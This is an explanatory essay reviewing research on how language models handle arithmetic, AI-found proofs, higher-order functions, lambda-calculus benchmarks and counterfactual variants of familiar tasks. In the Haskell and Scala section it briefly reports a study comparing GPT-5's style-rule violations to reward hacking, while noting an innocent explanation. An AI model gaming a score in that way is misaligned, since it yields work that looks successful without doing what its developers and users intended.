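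Addition gave a similar result. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. The second path used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active in texts that contained no explicit sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. The model apparently used the same piece of arithmetic to predict the year as it did to add two numbers.

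If a model represents a concept with one feature shared across languages, whatever it learns about that concept in English can help in a language with far less text. But English, French and Chinese are all very common, so we can't tell from the experiment how well this works for a rare language. The method also gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

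### A problem that nobody had solved

All these experiments used questions whose answers people already knew. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is probably the strongest case from research mathematics, where no one had written down the answers.

The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions on a set of on-off switches. Each condition involves three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". Solving the puzzle means deciding whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the number to try.

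Cleverer methods can do better than this. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how much better, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that there is some number c greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) time. If c were 1/10, for example, this minimum would double with every ten extra switches.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms, found by their models, that beat any such limit once the puzzle is large enough. The complexity theorists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n switches and m conditions as

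(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The second factor is the one that matters. Its exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever value of c one chooses, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn.

It does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant taken as 1, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million switches. It falls to 0.13n only at 2^10,000 switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method in practical 3-SAT programs. The result matters for theory because many proofs that other problems are hard assume the hypothesis.

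People contributed little to the discovery. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) says that OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, and that an OpenAI team then spent ten days rewriting an unreadable first version.

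Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check confirms that the proof establishes the theorem stated in the file, but a person still has to make sure that the stated theorem is the intended one. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' theorem statements. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, but the slower algorithm is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Within days, the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

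The models could not have copied the answer, because the question had been open for 27 years. According to Novaknown, Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger one. A system that only repeated the most common assumption in its training texts would hardly have refuted the hypothesis.

Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works on quite different subjects. Several are about 3-SAT itself, and at least three concern the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The citations suggest that the proof combines known ideas in a new way, although they don't show how much it relies on each work. Two companies' models also succeeded on the same day, perhaps because the necessary ideas were already in print and models had just become good enough to combine them.

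The kind of task was not rare either, since models train on a great many proofs and mathematical problems. The refutation is therefore strong evidence that a model can use known mathematics to reach a new result, but much weaker evidence about how it handles an unfamiliar kind of task.

### How far the results reach

The refutation was one of many such results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented results in fields as different as geometry, group theory and coding theory. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Open No More* that the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in early October. One of them gave a faster way to multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers), in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^2.25. The following month, OpenAI proved that no arithmetic circuit (a fixed scheme of additions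 and multiplications) can improve on the exponent 2.25. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) write that they had wondered whether someone would find a smaller exponent, but it had not occurred to them that anyone might prove 2.25 to be the best possible.

Some of these proofs clearly extend earlier work. One problem is how fast the chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls when the players share quantum entanglement. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a 2016 paper in which Yuen proved that the chance falls at least at a certain slow rate, but left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI's proof that it does builds on that paper and overcomes the limits of the older strategy. A month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and made little progress. A newer model may therefore solve a problem that another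 model could not, even when the published mathematics has hardly changed in between.

A list of solved problems is a poor measure of how often a model succeeds, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Fortnow and Gasarch report that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given in the October project, though these were problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years.

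A single success may take a lot of searching, as it did in an earlier project at Anthropic. In August 2026, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. (AI helped to prove it that November.) The model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After a second request, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of small programs. It found a new lower bound connected with those zeros but did not prove the hypothesis.

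Searching of this kind can turn a low success rate into a discovery. If each attempt has a chance p of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 650 succeeds is more than 99.8%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, but making many attempts still raises the chance of success. The failed attempts do no harm if a reliable check can pick out one that worked.

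A model can produce very long arguments without an error if its work is checked well enough. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude turned the proof of that theorem into a form that Lean could verify. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Lean accepted the finished proof as a whole. This shows that Claude and Lean together can be extremely reliable, but not how often Claude's first attempt at a step was right.

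Someone who asks a chatbot an unusual question usually gets one answer, and often nothing checks it. Even a model that has proved many theorems will give some of these users a wrong answer if it is right only 99 times out of 100. It may also spend far less effort on the question. About a hundred novels' worth of text, 14 million tokens, went into Anthropic's algorithm, while a model might answer `twice(twice)(add3)(10)` in a single line. If the expression looks easy, the model may never write out the steps that would have corrected a hasty guess of 16.

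## How well do models handle functions of functions?

The expression `twice(twice)(add3)(10)` is a flawed test because a wrong rule also gives the right answer. The rule is that each `twice` doubles the number of times `add3` runs, which correctly gives two runs for one `twice` and four for two. It can only fail with three or more, so `twice(twice)(twice)(add3)(0)` is a better test. Under the rule, `add3` would run eight times and the answer would be 24, but the correct answer is 48.

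### Working through the third `twice`

The definition is still `twice(f)(x) = f(f(x))`. Successive brackets apply from left to right, so the first `twice` takes the second as `f` and the third as `x`.

1. The definition turns `twice(twice)(twice)` into `twice(twice(twice))`.
2. The whole line is now `twice(twice(twice))(add3)(0)`. The outermost `twice` has `twice(twice)` as its f and `add3` as its x, so the line becomes `twice(twice)(twice(twice)(add3))(0)`.
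3. The inner part, `twice(twice)(add3)`, runs `add3` four times, so it adds 12.
4. The remaining `twice(twice)` runs that function four times. Four additions of 12, starting from 0, make 48.

That is 16 additions of 3. Eight is a tempting guess partly because it is correct for the similar-looking expression `twice(twice(twice(add3)))(0)`, where each `twice` acts on a function that adds. In the test expression, `twice(twice)` acts on `twice` itself and applies it four times, so the number of additions doubles four times instead of three.

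The guess is also tempting because doubling works for the shorter expressions, where 2 × 2 and 2² are equal. The mistake shows up sooner with a function `thrice`, which applies another function three times. `thrice(thrice)(add3)` runs `add3` 3³ = 27 times, whereas multiplying would give 9. A careful test would mix the two functions, since `twice(thrice)(add3)` runs `add3` 9 times and `thrice(twice)(add3)` runs it 8 times.

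The benchmarks below test related skills, such as keeping track of what each function takes and returns, but none requires a model to produce these particular numbers. Some use a notation that needs a short introduction.

### Lambda notation and Church numerals

The λ-calculus, which Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, lets one write a function without naming it. For example, `λx. x + 3` is `add3`, the function that takes x and returns x + 3. To apply a function, one writes its argument after it, so `(λx. x + 3) 10` equals 13. The function `twice` is `λf. λx. f (f x)`.

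Each step of *β-reduction* replaces the variable with the argument. When no more steps are possible, the expression is in *normal form*, which is the final answer.

The pure λ-calculus contains only variables, functions and application. It has no plus sign and no 3, so numbers have to be functions too. The scheme in which `twice` stands for 2 uses *Church numerals*, which look like this in λ-notation:

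```
0 = λf. λx. x
1 = λf. λx. f x
2 = λf. λx. f (f x)
3 = λf. λx. f (f (f x))
```

Addition takes two numerals, m and n, applies f to x n times, and then applies it m more times:

`plus = λm. λn. λf. λx. m f (n f x)`

So 2 + 1 works out as follows:

```
plus 2 1
→ λf. λx. 2 f (1 f x)
→ λf. λx. 2 f (f x)
→ λf. λx. f (f (f x))
```

The last line is 3. Every arithmetic operation in this system is a function whose arguments are functions of functions.

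Names don't affect what a function does. `λx. x + 3` and `λy. y + 3` are the same function, and `twice` would do the same thing under any other name. This is also true of ordinary programs, as long as the renaming is consistent. A model that follows definitions should therefore cope with unhelpful names.

### Swapped names

In the programming language Python, functions are values like any other, and one line is enough to swap the names of two built-in functions:

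`len, print = print, len`

Normally `len` returns the length of its input and `print` displays its input. After this line, `print("cat")` returns 3 and `len("cat")` displays the word. To display the length of x, a programmer has to write `len(print(x))`, because the usual `print(len(x))` causes an error.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports that language models failed to write correct Python after swaps of this sort, and that some became more confident in the wrong code as they got larger. Researchers call this *inverse scaling*, since larger models usually do better. A plausible explanation is that `len` measures length in practically all existing Python code, so a one-line swap in the prompt has to outweigh millions of examples, and larger models learn such regularities more firmly.

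Those models are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2025 or 2026, though it would be cheap to run. The closest later evidence comes from a test that removes the meaningful names altogether.

### Removing the names

He, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced this test, TF-Bench, in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*. Models must give the *type* of a function, which describes what goes in and what comes out. For example, `not` turns true into false and false into true, so its type is `Bool -> Bool`. System F is a version of the λ-calculus with types, in which one function can work on many kinds of data. It is the core of Haskell, the language the test uses.

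In one of the tasks, the model sees the types of `not`, the dot and `span`, and the definition of a function that combines them:

`break p = span (not . p)`

The dot is itself a higher-order function, with the type `(b -> c) -> (a -> b) -> a -> c`. It takes two functions and returns the one that applies the second and then the first. `span` takes a test and a list, and returns two lists, so its type is `(a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])`. To find the type of `break`, one can start with `not . p`. Since `not` needs a true-or-false value, p must return one, so p has the type `a -> Bool`. The combination has this type too, which is what `span` expects as its first argument. Once `span` has its test, it still needs a list and then returns a pair of lists. The answer is therefore

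`break :: (a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])`

and the Haskell compiler can confirm it. The second version of the task is the same problem with all the meaningful names gone. `span` becomes `f2`, `not` becomes `f3`, the dot becomes `f4` and `Bool` becomes `T1`, while the type variables turn into `t1`, `t2` and `t3`. The definition now reads:

```
f1 p = f2 (f3 `f4` p)
```

The reasoning doesn't change at all, and the answer is `(t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])`. He and colleagues prepared 188 functions in both versions and gave them to 64 models, averaging three runs. They marked an answer as right even if it used other letters for the type variables, as long as the structure was the same. These are some of the results:

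| Model | With names (% right) | Without names (% right) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4 | 55.9 | 38% |
| o3 | 81.9 | 52.7 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7 | 51.6 | 40% |
| o3-mini | 90.4 | 48.4 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7 | 44.2 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 38.1 | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.9 | 33.5 | 59% |

The models lost between a third and three-fifths of their right answers when the function names were replaced with labels such as `f1`. All 188 functions come from Haskell's standard library, whose documentation states their types, so a model that sees the name `break` may remember the answer, but it can't do that with `f1`. The scores with names therefore partly measure memory, and the scores without names are a better estimate of how often these models could work out a type.

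They may still underestimate it a little. People also find code full of names like `f2` and `f4` hard to read, because the names are easy to mix up. Invented but distinctive names would separate the two effects, because they would remove the memory aid without making the code look so uniform. He and colleagues designed their renaming so that other researchers can substitute any names, including misleading ones, so someone could also use it to repeat the Python experiment on newer models.

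Three of the models could run with their reasoning switched on or off, and all three did better with it on. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 5.3 points on the version with names and 20.7 on the version without, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2.7 and 9.0. He and colleagues divide the second gain by the first and treat a high ratio as a sign that the extra reasoning is genuine. The ratio is 3.9 for Gemini and 3.4 for Claude, but it tends to be higher for models that had little room to improve on the version with names, where Claude already got 87.8% right without reasoning. Reasoning removed 22% of Claude's mistakes with names and 17% without, compared with 24% and 30% of Gemini's. Only Gemini's figures therefore suggest that reasoning helped more when memory was of no use.

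Further training on code sometimes lowered scores on the version without names. Training a Mistral model with 22 billion weights on code, which produced Codestral, raised its score from 61.2% to 63.3% with names but lowered it from 19.7% to 11.2% without them. A model can therefore get better at ordinary code while getting worse at the reasoning that should underlie it. A large DeepSeek model, however, gained 25.5 points without names from training on code, and every model with extra training in mathematics improved on both versions.

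The newest model in this comparison dates from April 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what a leading model would score at the end of 2026.

### Writing Haskell and OCaml

Types are only part of functional programming, a style in which programs consist mainly of functions applied to other functions. Haskell and OCaml are built for it. Scala mixes it with the more common *imperative* style, in which a program is a series of commands that change stored values. Java is mainly imperative.

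*Perish or Flourish* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on the same 721 programming problems in all four languages. The problems came from LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews. Each model had one attempt at each problem, and its program had to pass every test.

| Model | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.2% | 9.4% | 19.3% | 22.2% |
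| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 61.1% |

Lang and colleagues emphasise that the gap between Haskell and Java grew with each model, from 8 points to 16.5 and then to nearly 19. As a share of the Java score, however, the gap rose from 36% for GPT-3.5 to 38% and then fell to 31% for GPT-5. The equivalent figure for OCaml fell from 58% to 15%.

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from trouble with Haskell's grammar and types. The Haskell compiler rejected 24.3% of GPT-5's programs, while the Java compiler rejected 4.6%. Among the programs that compiled, 56% passed in Haskell and 64% in Java. If GPT-5 mainly struggled with the idea of passing functions around, this second difference would probably be larger, although Haskell's strict compiler catches some logic errors before any test runs. Lang and colleagues suggest that the models did worse in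 Haskell because they had seen much less of it.

These scores are also far below what GPT-5 could do, because the researchers switched off its reasoning to make it comparable with the older models. LeetCode doesn't support Haskell or OCaml, so they translated its Python templates automatically, and GPT-4o wrote some of the tests. Any faulty test would lower the scores in all four languages.

The style of the programs is perhaps more revealing. The Scala programs used `return` 236 times, although Scala programmers avoid it because it belongs to the imperative style. The models were apparently writing something close to Java in Scala's syntax. GPT-5's correct programs also broke more style rules than GPT-4o's, which Lang and colleagues compare to *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But GPT-5 may simply have solved harder problems, which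 need longer programs with more places to break a rule. Either way, a model can solve LeetCode problems without using higher-order functions.

### A university course

Functional programming coursework requires students to use functions of functions. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, gave nine models the homework from a second-year OCaml course at McGill University. The homework consisted of ten assignments with 53 tasks. The third assignment introduces higher-order functions such as `map`, and the fourth and fifth cover *continuations*.

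A continuation is a function that represents the rest of a calculation. In *continuation-passing style*, a function doesn't return its result. It takes an extra argument, k, and passes the result to that. Here is the factorial function, which multiplies together all the whole numbers up to n:

```
fact(0, k) = k(1)
fact(n, k) = fact(n − 1, λr. k(n × r))
```

At each step, the function wraps k in a new function that does one more multiplication later. `fact(2, k)` first becomes `fact(1, λr. k(2 × r))`, and the next step wraps this continuation in another that multiplies by 1. When n reaches 0, the program passes 1 to the outermost wrapper, which passes 1 × 1 to the inner one, which multiplies by 2 and passes the result, 2, to k. Each step is easy on its own, but one has to keep track of several unfinished functions at once, much as with `twice(twice)(twice)`.

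Zhang and colleagues graded the programs as teachers would. To reach the top grade, "mastery", a program had to pass the tests and use the technique that the assignment asked for. A model that solved a problem with a loop when the homework required a higher-order function got a lower grade, whereas a model could pass the LeetCode problems without using higher-order functions.

The best models reached mastery on 74% of the problems, and GPT-4o on 69.8%. BURST, a specialised program that generates OCaml code by older methods, solved 11.3%. The average over all nine models was below 50%. Every model did worse on the assignments about the theory of programming languages, such as writing a type checker, than on basic programming. Some models did worse at explaining concepts. GPT-4o answered 58.4% of the 50 conceptual questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, answered 16.8%.

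The models date from early 2025 or before. They received each assignment whole, with up to 13 tasks, had to answer with code only and couldn't run anything. So in some of the 26% of cases where the best models fell short, a single error message would have been enough for the model to find its mistake.

Many human developers also struggle with higher-order functions and recursion, according to Lang and colleagues. In the McGill course, 169 students let the researchers use logs of their work, which contained more than 270,000 events such as compiling or testing a program. Zhang and colleagues took 150 faulty programs from these logs, spread evenly across the ten assignments and across syntax, type and logic errors. The models were about 5% better at repairing syntax and type errors than logic errors.

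A student who gets `map` wrong in the third week may still come to understand it. Students compile the program, read the error and try again, and most of the 270,000 events presumably record this process. A fair comparison would have to give models and students the compiler and the same number of attempts.

### Programs made of nothing but functions

In April 2026 the programmer Victor Taelin published λ-bench, a set of 120 problems in the pure λ-calculus. According to AI Beat (2026), the model has to write its programs in Lamb, a minimal language with named definitions but no built-in numbers, lists or true-or-false values. A program that adds two numbers therefore has to work roughly as `plus` does above. The harder problems include a Sudoku solver and a type checker.

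Each problem also specifies how to encode the data. Besides Church's method there is *Scott encoding*, in which a number other than zero holds the number before it:

```
0     = λs. λz. z
n + 1 = λs. λz. s n
```

Subtracting 1 is easy with Scott numerals, because each numeral contains the one before it, but awkward with Church numerals. Addition is easier with Church numerals. A model that has memorised a program for one encoding can't use it with the other, and must work out what the new definitions imply. An answer counts as correct only if it reduces to the right normal form in every test.

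AI Beat reported these scores in April:

| Model | Problems solved (of 120) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55 |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |

The first four rows are the best evidence so far that models can handle functions of functions. The λ-calculus is well documented, but programs in Lamb must be very rare in any training data. Four models from three companies still solved about nine in ten of the problems with one attempt at each.

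The three zeros are no evidence of inability until someone publishes the models' answers, although AI Beat takes them as a sign that the ability appeared suddenly between one generation of models and the next. The problems include adding Church numerals, which textbooks explain and which takes one line. It would be strange for three leading models to fail at this as well as at all 119 other problems. The score would also have been zero if the testing software had rejected the format of their answers or if the requests had failed.

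GPT-5.5's score has a known problem of this kind. According to a comment on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Taelin had apparently run it through OpenAI's coding tool. When Taelin used OpenAI's programming interface instead, GPT-5.5 rose to the top of the ranking. The table also listed Kimi K2.6 under two labels with very different results.

Each model attempted only 120 problems, once each, so small differences in score, such as the two-problem difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could easily be luck. One participant in the discussion calculated that distinguishing a model with a true success rate of 50% from one with a rate of 51% would take 39,440 attempts per model, or about 329 per problem.

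No model in the original results solved the problems that asked for a fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. The web is full of programs for it, but one participant pointed out that nearly all of them store numbers in an array and jump straight to any position, whereas a Church-encoded list makes the program walk through the items one by one. Copying the usual design therefore doesn't work, and a model has to rethink the method for the new encoding. If this explains the failures, they are a clear case of models failing to carry a familiar algorithm over to a new setting.

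Another participant found the instructions too terse to show which number system was meant, and a chatbot also described them as ambiguous. The chatbot could explain the numbers once it was given a worked solution. So the models may have failed because the instructions didn't make clear what Taelin wanted. Taelin's earlier tutorial on this same transform in the λ-calculus was on the web, but that was apparently not enough for the models to succeed.

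Someone on the forum proposed a simpler test that would avoid these doubts, in which models reduce random λ-expressions without tools. The instructions would fit on one line, and a short program can produce endless new expressions and compute their normal forms, so models could not have memorised the answers. The test would also allow the comparison needed for the `twice` example, between expressions with the same number of reduction steps but different depths of nesting.

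### Rules about rules

Higher-order functions also occur outside programming, wherever a rule refers to other rules. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HOLogicBench*, treat a policy as a function that takes a case and returns true or false. "Staff must fly economy" returns true for an economy ticket and false for one in business class. A medical exception to this policy takes a policy and returns a new one:

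`medical(P)(x) = P(x) or x has a doctor's note`

Like `twice`, `medical` accepts any suitable function. Applied to the travel policy, it produces a policy that approves business-class tickets accompanied by a doctor's note. Wu and colleagues distinguish five such operations: overriding one policy with another, changing a policy into a new one, combining two policies, restricting a policy to certain people, and checking whether every policy in a set meets some requirement.

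One benchmark has 1,379 cases based on simplified criminal law, invented regulations and a Chinese university's expense rules. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified the answer to every case. The 16 model configurations tested got 53.9% right on average, and the best, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 66.0%.

| Operation | Rules per case | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One policy overrides another | 7.4 | 79.4% |
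| Every policy must meet a condition | 7.9 | 81.3% |
| A policy changes into a new one | 12.0 | 69.3% |
| Two policies combine | 25.1 | 44.5% |
| The facts select a policy | 25.7 | 43.5% |

Accuracy falls almost in step with the number of rules (see the middle column), so the results probably don't mean that models understand exceptions but not combinations. The last two rows also share at least 634 cases, so they are hardly separate results. A case with 25 rules takes about 40 steps of reasoning, compared with 12 or 13 for the first two rows, but the models' answers averaged just 445 tokens, so they may often have skipped steps.

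Higher-order rules can't be the whole problem if models handle them well in short cases. They may still add some difficulty, which one could test by comparing cases that use them with ordinary cases that have the same number of rules and steps.

Thinking for longer helped some models much more than others. MiniMax-M3's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 61.9% with its thinking mode on, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose only from 51.3% to 51.9%. On cases where one policy overrides another, DeepSeek's thinking mode lowered its accuracy from 77.6% to 70.5%.

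Most of these models are small or cheap versions, and none of the four that solved about 90% of λ-bench is among them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 45% on both tests, so the low average here may reflect the choice of models more than the difficulty of rules in law and finance. By the spring of 2026, the leading models had evidently learned to write programs using only functions. Mid-range models still failed that year on long cases with dozens of interacting rules. The tests with stripped and swapped names have not been repeated on models newer than the spring of 2025.

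## What happens when one rule of a familiar task changes?

Tests with stripped or swapped names change only what things are called. Researchers can also keep the names and change one rule. A model that has learned a general procedure should cope with the new rule, whereas one that has learned only the usual case should fail. Addition is a simple example because carrying works the same way in every number base.

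In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" stands for nine, so the same digits add up differently:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which base 9 writes as 10. Write down 0 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. Write down 0 and carry 1.
3. The last carried 1 goes in front, so the answer is 100.

In base 10, the two numbers are 25 and 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9. Anyone who knows how to carry only has to change the total at which they carry.

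*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that the usual label for such variants, *counterfactual tasks*, is too loose. In the stricter sense, a counterfactual question requires first inferring a hidden fact. Suppose Ann paid £12 for apples at £3 each. To work out what she would have paid at £2 each, one must first infer that she bought four apples. Models do worse on such questions. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o got 93.1% right when the question only changed a stated condition and 68.6% when the model also had to infer something hidden. Adding in base 9 is the easier sort, since the prompt states the new rule and nothing is hidden.

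### Familiar tasks with one change

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built a suite of 11 tasks in this way and gave both versions of each to GPT-4 and three other models of the time. These are some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual (% right) | Changed (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
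| Predicting what a Python program returns | Positions in a list count from 0 | Positions count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Normal compass | North and south swap | 98.0 | 71.0 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Normal compass | The compass turns by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swap | 87.8 | 53.6 |
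| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Numbers all the same or all different | Exactly two numbers the same | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 98.8 | 82.7 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so GPT-4's 53.6% accuracy is barely better than guessing. On most of the other tasks, GPT-4 still did much better than chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that models mix transferable reasoning with habits that work only under the usual rule.

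They also checked whether each model had understood the changed rule. For the compass, they asked which way each direction now pointed. With the compass turned by 180°, GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly but placed all the objects correctly only 9% of the time, so it could state the rule but usually failed to apply it. In base 9, the check was to name the next number. GPT-4 scored 90%, so misreading the base might explain about 10 of the 60 points it lost, but hardly more. Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 named the next number in base 9 only about half the time, so their wrong sums are weak evidence about whether they could add.

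A changed rule may make the task harder, but difficulty doesn't explain the order of GPT-4's scores in different number bases. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Yet base 16 needs six extra digits, usually the letters A to F, and GPT-4 got 74.0% right in base 16 and only 56.5% in base 11. Programmers often use base 16, whereas base 11 is hardly used at all. GPT-4 also scored higher in base 8, which programmers use too, than in base 9 (60.2% against 38.6%).

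Showing GPT-4 worked sums in the prompt closed most of the gap. With 16 examples, it scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in both base 8 and base 10. Wu and colleagues stress that the improvement was levelling off before base 9 matched base 10. But the examples didn't change the model's weights, so GPT-4 was evidently capable of much more than the 38.6% it scored without examples.

Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on these tasks. The closest retest uses smaller open models from 2025. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of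 40% of the problems, a higher share than for any other combination of base and operation.

Some of the failures in Liu and colleagues' data were due to unreliability. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, got only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt but solved 98% within 32 attempts. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of success, the model would solve about 93% of the problems in 32 attempts, so it behaves as if it can carry in base 7 but usually makes a mistake. The same model never correctly multiplied base-7 numbers of seven or more digits.

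The way a model begins its answer can determine whether it gets the answer right. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) gave questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (the answer is 12) to small models that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The models mostly reasoned straight to an answer without checking it. When the researchers forced them to begin with a word like "Okay", which in these models tends to start longer reasoning that includes checks, accuracy rose by up to 60%. The models could already reason more carefully, but usually didn't on questions where it would have helped.

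### One cipher, many shifts

Number bases differ in several ways at once, such as the number of digits and the length of the answer, so a shift cipher is a cleaner test. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at *a* after *z*. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "omf". Decoding the two takes almost the same work, though counting back 12 places should be slightly easier than 13.

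Some shifts are much more common than others. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, while tutorials often show shifts of 1 and 3. If a shift's rarity matters more than its difficulty, models should do well on these three and badly on the shifts next to them.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in shift ciphers, telling it which shift they had used and showing it an example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3% for every other shift. The "embers" are traces of next-word prediction that remain in a model's behaviour even on tasks that have little to do with predicting ordinary text.

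One such trace has to do with the answer rather than the task. The steps for decoding a cipher are the same whether or not the hidden message makes sense. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example where this difference did affect a model's answer. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo". GPT-4o had apparently replaced a meaningless string with an English word that starts with the same two letters.

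OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first test of whether training a model to reason would remove these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the effects were much weaker in o1. On five tasks, each with a common and a rare version, o1 scored about the same on both versions, while the older models did much worse on at least some of the rare ones.

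The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. In one, o1 had to sort words that all began with *i*, and it now did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the other, it decoded messages of different likelihoods with shifts of 13 and 12. The shift made little difference for likely messages, but o1 did better with 13 on unlikely ones. Accuracy also depended on the likelihood of the message, ranging from 47% for the least likely to 92% for the most likely.

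When o1 formed acronyms from the first letter of each word, the common version of the task, it scored 100%, and with the second letter it scored 99.9%. Yet it used far more tokens in its hidden chain of thought on the rare version. The scores alone would not have revealed this difference, and a model with a tight token limit might have given more wrong answers on the rare version.

Later work on rare shifts still uses old models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating task instructions and tests it on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and o3-mini. The instructions helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they spelled out what to do at the end of the alphabet. They made GPT-4o worse, as it kept mixing up the positions of *s* and *t*. It is unknown how much of the gap between common and rare shifts remains in the leading models of late 2026, but a large gap would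 be surprising, because some models of 2026 can handle an alphabet in a completely new order.

### A new order for the alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *ijk* in the same way. The usual answer is *ijl*, because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on letter-string puzzles and several other kinds of analogy. They took this as evidence that analogical reasoning had emerged in the model.

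GPT-3 had seen the alphabet many times, so in *Response* (2023) Hodel and West put a shuffled one before each puzzle, beginning x y l k w b f z t n. In this order k follows l, so *xyl* changes to *xyk*, and the same change turns *fzt* into *fzn*. They made some puzzles harder by using steps of two letters instead of one.

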